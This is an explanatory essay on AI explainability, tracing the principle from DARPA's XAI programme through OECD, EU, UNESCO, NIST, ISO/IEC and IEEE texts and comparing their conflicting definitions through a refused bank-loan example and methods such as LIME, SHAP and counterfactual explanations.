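# What AI explainability requirements mean, and why the principle is hard to put into practice

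## Where the explainability principle comes from and what it asks for

In artificial intelligence (AI), explainability is the extent to which someone can give a particular audience reasons for what a system does. Governments, companies and international bodies commonly list it among their principles for AI, usually next to transparency. Transparency is the wider practice of disclosing information about a system, which need not include explaining individual outputs. Many documents that use the two terms define neither.

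Suppose a bank's automated system rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks the bank to explain the decision. The bank could tell her the rule, meaning the general method the system uses to decide all applications. It could show her the data about her that the system used and where it came from, which would reveal any error in her credit file that might otherwise go unnoticed. It could give her the reasons, the facts about her that counted most heavily against her. Or it could tell her what to change to get the loan.

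All of these are explanations in ordinary speech, and each can be true without providing the others. An applicant who learns that her debts counted against her still does not know how much she would have to pay off. If the bank tells her that clearing one credit card would have been enough, she still does not know whether it had her income right. None of these answers settles whether it is fair to judge borrowers this way, which may be what she wanted to ask.

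### Trained models and black boxes

How hard the request is to meet depends partly on the system. If the bank's staff wrote the lending rules themselves, they can look them up. To build a trained model, developers instead collect records of past loans, each with some facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. They run a procedure that adjusts a set of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs closely match the recorded outcomes. The model combines a new applicant's details with those parameters to produce a score, and the bank refuses applications that score below some cut-off.

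In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, writes that developers choose a model's design and the conditions under which it learns, but typically not the value of any specific parameter or how the model reaches an answer.

A patient person can go through a model that has only a dozen parameters, one for each fact about the applicant. Engineers call a model a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot make sense of what happens between. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an essay on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes the difficulty to the number of parameters, the many layers in which designers arrange them, and non-linear dependencies. Non-linear means, roughly, that an input has no fixed effect. Extra income, for example,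 might matter a great deal for an applicant with heavy debts and hardly at all for one without. In a large neural network, a type of model built from many layers of simple calculations, these effects compound, so the bank's own engineers could print out every parameter and still be unable to say why one application failed.

People also call a model a black box when its owner keeps it secret. Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity, because publishing the parameters ends the secrecy but leaves the model just as complex.

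### The main kinds of explanation

One solution is to use a model simple enough for a person to read. In a points-based scorecard, each fact about the applicant adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. A small decision tree reaches its result through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Interpretability usually means how far a person can follow a model by looking at the model itself. Newman's example of a useful explanation for a consumer is a credit scoring system of this kind, which shows people which factors, such as a late payment, lowered their score. But being able to read a model doesn't resolve every objection to it. Newman also recalls the students in England who protested when they learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades, partly on the basis of their schools' past results, even though they could see how it worked.

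If the bank keeps its complex model, it can use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made after the model has produced its output. The most common type is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The two best-known feature attribution methods are LIME and SHAP.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) starts with a single application. The software makes many slightly altered copies of it, for example with a little more income or a shorter employment history, and runs them all through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves for applicants similar to this one, and may be quite wrong for others.

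SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players, and the payout is the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. The software calculates how the score changes when each input is added to different combinations of the others, then averages those changes to get each input's share. The shares add up to the whole gap. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software substitutes a value, often taken from other applicants, and the choice of applicants affects the result. With either method, the explanation the bank gives comes from a second calculation about its model. How accurately the explanation describes what the model did is called its faithfulness.

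A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have led to a different output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed less on her credit cards. Software can find such explanations without looking inside the model, by trying changes, preferably small ones, until the result flips. There are usually several ways to flip a refusal, and someone has to choose which to report. Some are useless to the applicant, such as being five years older. Making the reported change also does not guarantee approval, because the bank may have retrained its model by the time she applies again.

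### From DARPA to UNESCO

People have wanted explanations from AI since at least the 1970s, when builders of rule-based medical programs had them print out the rules behind a piece of advice. Much of the present vocabulary became common because of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*).

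Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a DARPA briefing for prospective contractors, listed what users of an opaque system want to know: why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it and how they can correct an error. DARPA expected to pay 8 to 12 teams between $800,000 and $2 million a year each to build systems that could answer these questions. Teams could alter deep learning so that the features inside a network were easier to explain, train models with a more readable structure from the start, or infer an explainable model from the behaviour of a black box. A chart in the briefing shows the most accurate techniques as the least explainable. Gunning marked its explainability axis "notional", so the chart illustrates the problem without measuring it, though people still often present the trade-off as a fact about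 machine learning.

Gunning had in mind users who work with a system day after day and need to know when to believe it. One of DARPA's test areas involved an analyst deciding which flagged items in a mass of images and video to pursue, and the other involved an operator deciding which missions to delegate to an autonomous drone. Gunning therefore proposed to judge explanations by their effect on the user. Evaluators would ask users how clear and useful an explanation was, check whether they could predict what the system would do next, and see whether their decisions improved. These measures are poorly suited to a loan applicant who has been refused, because she has no task to perform better with the system's help and wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what she can do about it.

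Policymakers took up the idea with people like her in mind. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that the European Commission set up, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *European Commission*). The group named four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability". *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) interprets explicability as covering what a system can do, what it is for, and how and why it arrives at its outputs, with the form of the explanation depending on the recipient's expertise. On that reading, a bank would have to give some explanation of why it uses the system at all, which no feature attribution can provide.

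The OECD, most of whose members are wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, a set of principles, on 22 May 2019. According to *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, the principles are not legally binding, and the OECD revised them in May 2024 in response to general-purpose and generative AI. As of that revision, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed them, according to OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

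The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* calls for those who build and run AI systems to give the people affected enough information to understand an output and to challenge it if it harms them. The duty to describe the data, factors or logic behind an output applies only "where feasible and useful". The accompanying rationale gives reasons for this limit: explainability may reduce accuracy, endanger privacy or security, and cost small firms more than they can easily bear. It also suggests several forms of explanation. A bank could name the main or determining factors in the decision, describe the data, logic or algorithm behind it, or explain why a similar-looking application had a different result. The OECD lets the bank choose among these forms, which overlap heavily with the answers it could have given its applicant at the outset.

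UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It states that a person whose rights a decision affects should be able to obtain the reasons for it and put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. In this respect it is more concrete than the OECD's text.

### How many guidelines include it

Many such documents already existed by the time UNESCO acted. In the best-known count, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Transparency featured in 73 of them, more than any other principle, followed by justice and fairness with 68.

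Jobin and her co-authors counted 73 documents under a broad heading of transparency, which also covered explainability, explicability, interpretability, understandability, communication and disclosure, so the total is not a count of calls for explanation. A company's promise to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot could count towards it, as could a promise to give reasons for every refusal. The documents also differed on what should be disclosed, from source code and the use of data to a system's limitations, the laws that apply to it and the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly favoured audits as the means, while private companies mostly favoured technical solutions. The figure does show wide agreement by 2019 that AI guidelines should include some kind of openness.

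A smaller review by Thilo Hagendorff found much the same. He examined 22 major guidelines and found transparency or openness in 73% of them, according to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Only one of the 22 had any notes on how to apply its principles technically, and those were few and limited. Both counts are now out of date, as *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) put the number of AI ethics documents at several hundred.

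### From a principle to a test

The Atlantic Council (2021), a think tank in Washington, observed that writing such a document is in many ways the easiest part of the work, and that it is much harder to specify what a concept like explainability involves and requires. A principle here means a broad statement of what AI should be like, with no test for whether anyone has met it, while a requirement is specific enough for someone to check. Turning a principle into a requirement usually takes several steps, with different people responsible for each. The examples below are illustrations for the refused loan, not quotations from any law or standard.

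| Step | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | International bodies, governments, companies | AI decisions should be explainable to the people they affect. |
| Legal duty | Legislatures, with regulators and courts interpreting it | A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons. |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies | The documentation of a credit model must name the explanation method and its known limits. |
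| Engineering requirement | The software team at the lender or its supplier | Each refusal letter must list the inputs that lowered the score most. |
| Test | Testers and auditors | For a sample of refusals, improve the listed inputs and check that the scores rise. |

Each step down the table requires a choice that the step above left open. The word "explainable" in the first row leaves a legislature to decide whether applicants should get the rule, the data, the reasons or advice on what to change. The legal duty in the second row specifies reasons, but not how a lender should identify them when its model has thousands of parameters. The engineering requirement specifies a method, which a court might or might not accept. If nobody makes these choices at an earlier step, the software team will make them, quite possibly by using whichever tool is at hand.

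Writing for Brookings, Newman describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most used the methods internally, to help engineers check their own models, and struggled to go further because they were unclear about what the explanations were for. Official documents have been little help. Nannini and colleagues reviewed EU, US and UK policies and found that these often rested on coarse notions of explanation, and that the people who write AI standards had no consensus on how to define explainability or interpretability.

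Work on explainability does not always start with a principle. DARPA had ways to measure explanations before it had any legal duty to apply them to. US lenders had to tell applicants why they were refused decades before anyone published AI principles.

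## How official definitions of explainability differ

A software team that has to make the bank's lending system explainable could look up the term in at least eight texts, from the OECD, the EU expert group, a US government agency and the main international standards bodies. These texts differ on what an explanation explains and whom it is for. They also differ on whether explainability belongs to the model, to the system around it, or to what the bank tells people.

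### What each body means by the word

In the OECD's rationale for its principle, explainability means enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. On that wording, explainability is something the bank does for the refused applicant, so no model can be explainable by itself. The OECD says transparency "carries multiple meanings", including disclosing that AI is in use and helping people understand how a system is developed, trained and run. Transparency does not generally extend to disclosing source code or proprietary datasets, which may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

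The EU expert group made explainability one of three parts of transparency, according to *The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues, 2023). The other two are traceability, which concerns documenting data sets, algorithms and the steps leading to a decision, and communication, which includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Like the group's broader principle of explicability, explainability covers the bank's reasons for using the system. It also covers design choices and the system's influence on the bank's decision-making.

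The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance on AI is voluntary, published three accounts of what explainability means in under two years. The first, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8367; Broniatowski, 2021), draws on experimental psychology to argue that explaining and interpreting are different mental processes. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, usually in technical detail and often so that someone can improve the algorithm. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to what its user cares about. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation is that the software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

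Broniatowski also gives the example of a rejected rental application, which is similar to the refused loan. The explanation might name the type of model, list its coefficients and put the applicant's details into the equation to show that the result falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history, which she can understand and act on without knowing any machine learning.

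Five months later NIST published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8312), by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021). Broniatowski was a co-author, but the report takes a different approach. It defines an explanation as any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The first principle is that the system supplies an explanation. The second is that the intended recipients understand it, and the third is that it correctly reflects how the system produced its output, a property also called faithfulness. The fourth, which concerns the system more than the explanation, is that the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and only when its confidence in its output is high enough.

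The first principle, taken alone, "is independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible". A bank could satisfy it with a printout that is false or that nobody understands. Phillips and colleagues propose that systems meant to be explainable should follow all four principles. But they also write that a system must supply an explanation to count as explainable, and they treat the other three principles as properties of that explanation. A supplier could therefore cite the same report for either a very weak or a very demanding definition of "explainable".

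NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, repeats Broniatowski's distinction and adds transparency. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability can show why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST is now revising the framework.

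The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish their AI standards jointly. *SIST EN ISO IEC 22989* (2023), the Slovenian edition of their 2022 vocabulary of AI terms, defines explainability as the property of a system to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. It covers transparency in a separate clause. Their main text on explainability, the technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), was published in September 2025. It defines explainability as the property of a system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and use "explainability" as an umbrella term, whatever term regulators use.

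The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March has a fuller vocabulary, with separate terms for the two senses of "black box", secrecy and complexity. A closed box is a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, while an opaque box lacks "intrinsic interpretability", meaning that its structure does not hold its decision process in a form people can understand. The draft also distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for choosing that decision, whether or not they caused it. Either one counts as an explanation if it is put in terms humans can understand.

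The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, has a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which expressly covers loan recommendation systems. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information to a stakeholder. That information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. The draft treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

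The table's wording for the EU expert group comes from Schneeberger and colleagues, and its wording for IEEE 7001 comes from the draft of that standard. The interpretability entry for TS 6254 and the transparency entry for ISO/IEC 22989 come from the March 2025 draft of TS 6254. A dash means the table gives no definition for that term.

| Source | Explainability | Interpretability | Transparency | What is explained, and to whom | Where the property lies |
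|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Enabling people to understand how an outcome "was arrived at" | – | "carries multiple meanings" | An outcome, to the people it affects | Communication |
| EU expert group, in Schneeberger and colleagues | Explaining "both the technical processes of an AI system and the related human decisions" | – | Traceability, explainability and communication | Processes and human choices, to people with differing expertise | System and organisation |
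| NIST IR 8367, by Broniatowski | Ability to "accurately describe the mechanism, or implementation" | Ability to "contextualize a model's output" | – | The mechanism, to technical staff; the meaning, to people making decisions | The reader's understanding of the output |
| NIST IR 8312, by Phillips and colleagues | Supplying "evidence, support, or reasoning" | – | – | An output or process, to the intended recipient | System |
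| AI Risk Management Framework, by NIST | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" | "the meaning of AI systems' output" in view of its purpose | The extent to which information "is available to individuals interacting with such a system" | Operation and output, to operators, overseers and users | System |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Expressing the important factors behind a system's results in a way humans can understand | – | "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders" | Factors behind results, to humans in general; information about the system, to relevant stakeholders | System, by way of communication |
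| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" | Intrinsic: decision process held "in an intelligible way in its structure or content" | As in 22989 | Behaviour, to a given audience | System for explainability, model for intrinsic interpretability |
| IEEE 7001, in Winfield and colleagues | Extent to which decision-making is "accessible to non-expert stakeholders" | – | "the transfer of information" to a stakeholder, honest and meaningful | Internal state and decisions, to non-experts | System for explainability, communication for transparency |

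### Where the definitions conflict

The definitions conflict most over the applicant's question of why the bank refused her. The OECD counts answering it as explainability. Broniatowski counts it mostly as interpretability, because explanations in his sense suit engineers and would probably confuse her. The IEEE draft reverses his usage, reserving explainability for people who are not experts. A bank that promised its customers "explainability" might have to give them a plain account of the refusal under one definition and a list of coefficients under another.

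*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, a 2020 paper on regulation and technology, treats "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms because "explain" and "interpret" are synonyms in ordinary English. It adds that data scientists prefer "interpretability", while most policy documents use "explainability". *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), which compares research on explainable AI with the EU's AI Act, distinguishes the two terms. It defines an interpretable system as one simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to follow unaided, and an explainable system as one that automatically produces something in the form of an explanation along with its output. It also treats transparency and interpretability as the same concept when only the algorithm is considered.

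Official definitions also differ on how explainability relates to transparency. The EU expert group and the IEEE draft treat explainability as part of transparency. NIST's framework calls them distinct characteristics that support each other. The OECD puts both in one principle, and Schneeberger and colleagues complain that it draws no clear boundary between them, which makes it harder to work out what to build.

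The definitions also differ on whether an explanation has to be true. Broniatowski includes accuracy in his definition, and the IEEE draft requires honesty. Phillips and colleagues make accuracy a separate principle. The definition in TS 6254 has no such condition, although Schneeberger and colleagues record an earlier working definition, from the discussions around the standard, that required a system to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior". The March 2025 draft counts justifications as reasons, which weakens the argument that accuracy is implied because nobody can comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour from a false account of them.

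### Two hard cases

Suppose first that the bank uses a decision tree with 4,096 end points, each marked "approve" or "refuse". If the tree is balanced and every question has two answers, each application passes through only 12 questions, since 2¹² = 4,096. A loan officer could read an applicant's 12 answers in a minute, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind.

Now suppose the bank uses a large neural network and runs SHAP on every refusal. The average applicant scores 620 and this applicant scores 540. SHAP divides this 80-point shortfall among the factors in her application. It might assign minus 50 to her card debt, minus 25 to her short employment history, minus 15 to her income and plus 10 to everything else. The file then holds these four numbers next to the refusal, but the network itself is still unreadable.

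The verdicts below come from applying each text's wording to these cases. They are not rulings by the bodies themselves.

| Definition | Tree with 4,096 end points | Network with SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Depends on what the bank tells the applicant | Depends on what the bank tells the applicant |
| EU expert group | In part; the tree contains nothing about why the bank uses it | In part, for the same reason |
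| Phillips and colleagues, first principle only | Explainable, if someone can retrieve the path | Explainable |
| Phillips and colleagues, all four principles | Accurate; the rest depends on the reader and on known limits | Unsettled until someone checks the scores |
| Broniatowski | Explainable; interpretable only once someone relates the path to its purpose | Doubtful on both counts |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explainable to anyone who can follow the path; intrinsic interpretability unclear | Perhaps explainable to a data scientist, probably not to the applicant |
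| IEEE 7001 | Not explainable until someone makes the path accessible to non-experts | Not explainable until someone does the same with the scores |
| *Bridging the Transparency Gap* | Too complex to be interpretable; explainable only if software prints out a reason | Explainable but not interpretable |

People can agree on every fact about the tree and still give it opposite labels. Under Broniatowski's wording, the tree is explainable because the path records exactly how the output was produced, but it is not yet interpretable because nobody has said what the output means for the applicant. Under the wording in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, even a tree small enough to read at a glance would be interpretable but not explainable, unless the software also generated an explanation.

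Much also depends on whether the explanation covers one refusal or the whole lending policy. In the ISO/IEC draft, a local explanation describes how a model reached a single prediction, and a global one describes how it reaches predictions in general. The large tree gives good local explanations but poor global ones. The draft notes that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, but it gives no figure for where intelligibility ends, so a tree with 4,096 end points may or may not qualify as intelligible. If it doesn't, it is an opaque box even though anyone can read every rule in it.

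The definitions disagree in a different way about the network. Its SHAP scores satisfy the first NIST principle as soon as the software attaches them, whether or not they are right. They fit Broniatowski's definition of explanation poorly, because they divide the difference between two scores among the inputs without describing the mechanism that produced either score. They may not count as an interpretation in his sense either, since "minus 50" means nothing to the applicant until someone tells her that her card debt was the main problem. Once the bank tells her, the network seems to satisfy the OECD definition, as does the tree. That definition therefore barely distinguishes the two models, which is reasonable if the applicant's understanding is what matters but unhelpful to an engineer choosing between them.

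The result is least stable under TS 6254. Its definition refers to "a given human audience", so the bank can choose whom to satisfy, and its own data scientists are much easier to satisfy than its customers. Even if the scores turned out to misdescribe what drove the network's output, the bank might still present them as a justification.

### Two reviews from 2023

Nannini and colleagues noticed the problem in their 2023 review of EU, US and UK policy. They collected documents from government and agency websites and sorted them into communications, reports, regulations and standards. They included only the latest versions of material from 2018 onwards, and left out passages where "explanation" meant one person accounting to another for business conduct. They then looked for common themes and compared their findings with research on algorithms, human-computer interaction and ethics.

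Many documents were unclear about what technology they covered, switching between "AI", "machine learning" and "automated decision-making". They often referred to "end-users" without making clear whether these were the people operating a system or the people receiving an explanation. In the loan example, these are the loan officer and the applicant, who need quite different things. Nannini and colleagues also found that policy documents discussed three types of explainability, while the vast majority of research papers dealt only with the technical type, so a developer told to implement the other two might find no method for doing so.

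The three jurisdictions fell short in different ways. In the EU, neither data protection law nor the AI Act, then a draft, contained clear explainability requirements for end users. US policy focused mostly on research and innovation. The UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute had produced *Explaining Decisions with AI*, which Nannini and colleagues call the first comprehensive government technical report on the subject. It had separate parts for compliance teams, technical teams and managers, but it led to no binding rules. Coordination was poor even within single organisations. IEEE, for example, had separate working groups for a guide to explainable AI and a standard on it.

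They were also disappointed that NIST's two research reports had so little effect on its Risk Management Framework, which they thought gave only a coarse overview of the terms. That is a little harsh on the definitions, since the framework's wording follows Broniatowski closely. It is fair about the rest, because the framework contains no detailed account of explanation methods and no requirements for particular users. (Anyone following up their references should know that they swap the two NIST report numbers.)

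The review covered many drafts, and some have since become final. The AI Act is now law, and TS 6254, which Nannini and colleagues expected in 2024, was published in September 2025. TS 6254 partly addresses their complaint about unnamed audiences by including separate entries for developers, users, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", a group that would include the loan applicant. But it is guidance on methods and on who might want them, and does not specify which of these audiences a lender has to satisfy.

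Schneeberger and colleagues surveyed ethics guidelines, EU law and technical standards in the same year and found that lawyers and standards writers, like scientists, had no common vocabulary. They compared the result to the tower of Babel. They had expected more uniformity in law and standards than in science, because both fields aim for uniform definitions. EU law at the time did not explicitly define explainability or transparency, but they thought the standards bodies were getting closer to precise terms.

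Relying on standards bodies to define explainability is worrying as well as encouraging. These bodies are largely private, large companies can lobby them, and few scientists take part. They also charge for their texts, which is hard on small developers. TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) costs 204 Swiss francs, which is trivial for a bank but a barrier for small developers who need the definition that everyone is supposed to share.

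As a remedy, Schneeberger and colleagues proposed a vote. Organisers would collect the main definitions from leading papers and reviews, then ask the papers' authors and participants at major conferences to rate each for precision, clarity and comprehensiveness. They would show the voters the results and repeat the vote until opinions converged. This might well produce a better-worded definition. But the voters would be researchers, and the disputes above are largely about what lenders owe borrowers, a question on which researchers have no special authority.

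### Whether the wording needs to be uniform

One view is that these differences matter little, since engineers routinely define a word for the purposes of a single document. Winfield and colleagues take this view, arguing that there may be no universally accepted definition of any ethical value and that a standard needs only a workable one.

IEEE 7001 is good evidence that a contested word can be turned into a set of tests before everyone agrees on what it means. Its working group set a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each level above zero is a requirement, and an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably meets it. IEEE (2021) lists the standard as active.

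The large tree also supports the objection. Even if every body in the table adopted the TS 6254 definition, people would still argue about whether 4,096 end points are too many. The bank could settle the matter much faster with a local rule, for instance that any branch employee must be able to read out an applicant's path in plain words.

The objection is harder to sustain for the network, because there the choice of definition changes whether the system counts as explainable, and organisations use the word with each other without defining it. A supplier might sell the bank an "explainable" network, meaning that it meets the first NIST principle. The bank might then tell customers that its lending is explainable, meaning what the OECD means. The supplier would have delivered what it promised, and the bank would have made its promise in good faith, but the applicant would get four numbers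 that she cannot use and that nobody has checked.

A shared wording would have prevented this only if it had specified who must understand the scores and whether anyone must test their accuracy. The TS 6254 definition specifies neither. The supplier's contract could have covered both without any international agreement. Even the IEEE levels leave some doubt about who must understand, because the bank operates the system and a refused applicant is not clearly a "user". The levels that Winfield and colleagues describe for the general public start with a system identifying itself as a machine and go on to warnings about data collection. A bank that assessed itself against those levels alone could do well without telling the applicant why it refused the loan.

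## Why a single definition is hard to agree on

Better drafting would remove some of the differences between these definitions, but probably not all of them, because the word "explainable" leaves out two things that a tester has to know. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation answers someone's question.
2. Applicants, loan officers, developers and regulators ask different questions about the same lending system.
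3. An answer that serves one of these people can be useless to another.
4. So nobody can test whether the system is explainable until someone has named the audience and the purpose.

### Explanations as answers

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the computer scientist Tim Miller, reviews what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have learned about explanation. One of its main conclusions is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, and often doesn't say what the alternative is.

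When the refused applicant asks "why?", she may want to know why the bank turned her down when it approved her last year, or when it approved her brother, who earns the same. In the earlier SHAP example, her card debt counted most against her, followed by her short employment history. If her brother owes as much on his cards but has been in his job for ten years, her debt does not explain why the bank approved him and not her, but her employment history probably does. If the main change since last year is her card balance, her debt explains why the bank refused her this time. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, and she may not care about that comparison.

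Miller also treats explanation as social. The person explaining picks a few causes out of many, based on what the listener already believes, and the listener can ask follow-up questions. Few AI systems allow this kind of exchange. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Hoffman of 34 explainable AI systems published between 2019 and 2021. Systems that adapted to their users through interaction improved understanding the most, but designers used that approach the least. An applicant can't ask a refusal letter follow-up questions either, so the bank has to guess what the applicant wants to know.

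People sometimes need explanations they have not asked for. An applicant who does not know that the bank bought data about her will not ask where it came from. The premise therefore has to cover the questions she would ask if she knew more, and someone has to decide which questions those are.

### Who asks what

An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know what counted against her and whether she can do anything about it. The loan officer wants to know whether to override the refusal. A developer may suspect that the model has learned from an error in the records, such as one branch entering monthly income as annual income. A regulator cares less about any single refusal than about whether the bank treats groups of borrowers alike across thousands of refusals.

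Researchers who build models do not agree on a definition. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists 17 common terms, including "intelligibility", "sensemaking" and "rationalisation", that researchers often use interchangeably without defining any of them. Zachary Lipton made a similar complaint in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He found that people wanted interpretability for different reasons, such as trust, fairness or learning about causes, and used the word for several properties of a model.

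Lipton grouped three of these properties under "transparency", roughly what others call interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the procedure that trained it.

A lending model can have one of these properties and lack another. A clerk can add up the points on a ten-line scorecard, so the scorecard is simulatable. But if one line is a "behaviour index" the bank bought from a data company, perhaps nobody at the bank can say what that line means. The tree with 4,096 end points is decomposable but not simulatable. A statistician might be able to prove that a fitting procedure finds the best possible weights for a formula with 50,000 inputs, but the finished formula would still be far too long to read. Interpretability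 therefore depends on which property someone wants, and Lipton concluded from cases like these that simple linear models are not always more interpretable than neural networks.

### Why one answer may not serve everyone

Sokol and Flach define explainability by its effect on people. In their definition, a system is explainable to a chosen group if its members reach understanding by interpreting some insight into the model using what they already know and reasoning from it. They separate this from transparency, which also reduces opacity but need not lead to understanding, and illustrate the difference with decision trees of different sizes. If the bank published its large tree, its lending rules would be completely transparent, but almost nobody would understand its lending policy from them.

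How much a person needs to understand depends on what they have to do. Sokol and Flach borrow a distinction from Kulesza and colleagues between functional understanding, which is enough to use something, and structural understanding, which covers how and why it works. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it lights the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding also knows about the circuit and the filament, and could apply that to other circuits. The applicant mostly needs functional understanding, such as knowing that paying off a card would raise her score, and a table of parameters would be no use to her. The developer needs structural understanding to find a fault. An explanation like "too much card debt" would be little use to the developer, who already knows that the model penalises debt and wants to know whether it does so sensibly.

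A single explanation might still serve everyone. The bank could write one long document with a chapter for each reader. But to check whether a chapter was missing, someone would need to know who the readers were and what each of them was trying to do. The argument is therefore better read as a claim about testing explanations than as a claim that they cannot be shared.

### Two surveys of what people want

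*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys that offer some evidence on whether people's standards do shift in this way. In the first, 35 experts in explainable AI rated how important 12 criteria were for a good explanation, on a five-point scale. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as evaluating loan applications, and rated the criteria separately for up to six uses of an explanation: improving a model, assessing what it can do, supporting a decision, adjusting how the system behaves, learning about a subject and auditing. In the second, crowd workers with some investing experience answered similar questions, but they saw only an investment application and did not rate model improvement. The researchers kept 32 of the 37 crowd workers' responses, dropping five that were finished suspiciously fast.

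The experts rated the criteria differently depending on what the explanation was for (p = 0.038). They gave completeness, meaning that an explanation covers everything the system relies on, an average of 4.37 out of 5 for auditing but 3.11 for supporting a decision. With both groups combined, ease of understanding tied for first for assessing what a system can do (4.24) but ranked seventh for auditing (3.60). The type of application made no significant difference.

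The two groups also weighted the criteria differently overall (p = 0.002). When the aim was to adjust the system, the crowd workers rated personalisation at 4.09 and the experts rated it at 2.94. Liao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have pictured users asking the system questions until they found the setting to change, while the crowd workers may have preferred the system to adapt to them. But the groups did not differ significantly in how their ratings changed with the intended use of the explanation (p = 0.529).

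The surveys support naming the purpose more strongly than naming the audience. With only 67 people, they could easily have missed a real difference between the groups, and Liao and colleagues themselves call the samples small. The surveys also measured what people thought they wanted and did not test anyone's understanding. A bigger gap for the loan example is that none of the six uses was contesting a decision about oneself, although an earlier typology that Liao and colleagues discuss includes that use.

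People's priorities vary from use to use, but some of the results point towards agreement. Faithfulness had the highest average, at 4.31, and never fell below fourth place for any use in the combined results. Openness about an explanation's own limits and about the system's uncertainty came close behind, though current methods rarely support either.

### Objections to the argument

That stability gives some support to the view that a definition already exists. On this view, an explanation is whatever gives its recipient understanding. Recipients differ, but this doesn't undermine the concept, just as differences between feet don't undermine the concept of a shoe that fits. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), starts from a similar view. Its *What goes into an explanation?*, written with the Alan Turing Institute, uses a dictionary definition of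 an explanation as the reasons or details that someone gives to make something clear or easy to follow.

The ICO's account of what "explainability" means seems right, and it fairly corrects anyone who says the word has no meaning, but it doesn't give us a way to test for it. Everyone knows what it means for a watch to be water-resistant, but nobody can test one without knowing how deep and for how long. The ICO adds that people may differ in what they want to understand and in which details make it clear to them. Sokol and Flach's definition refers to a selected group but leaves someone else to select it. People could therefore agree on a definition and still have to decide, for every system, who needs to understand it and what they need to know.

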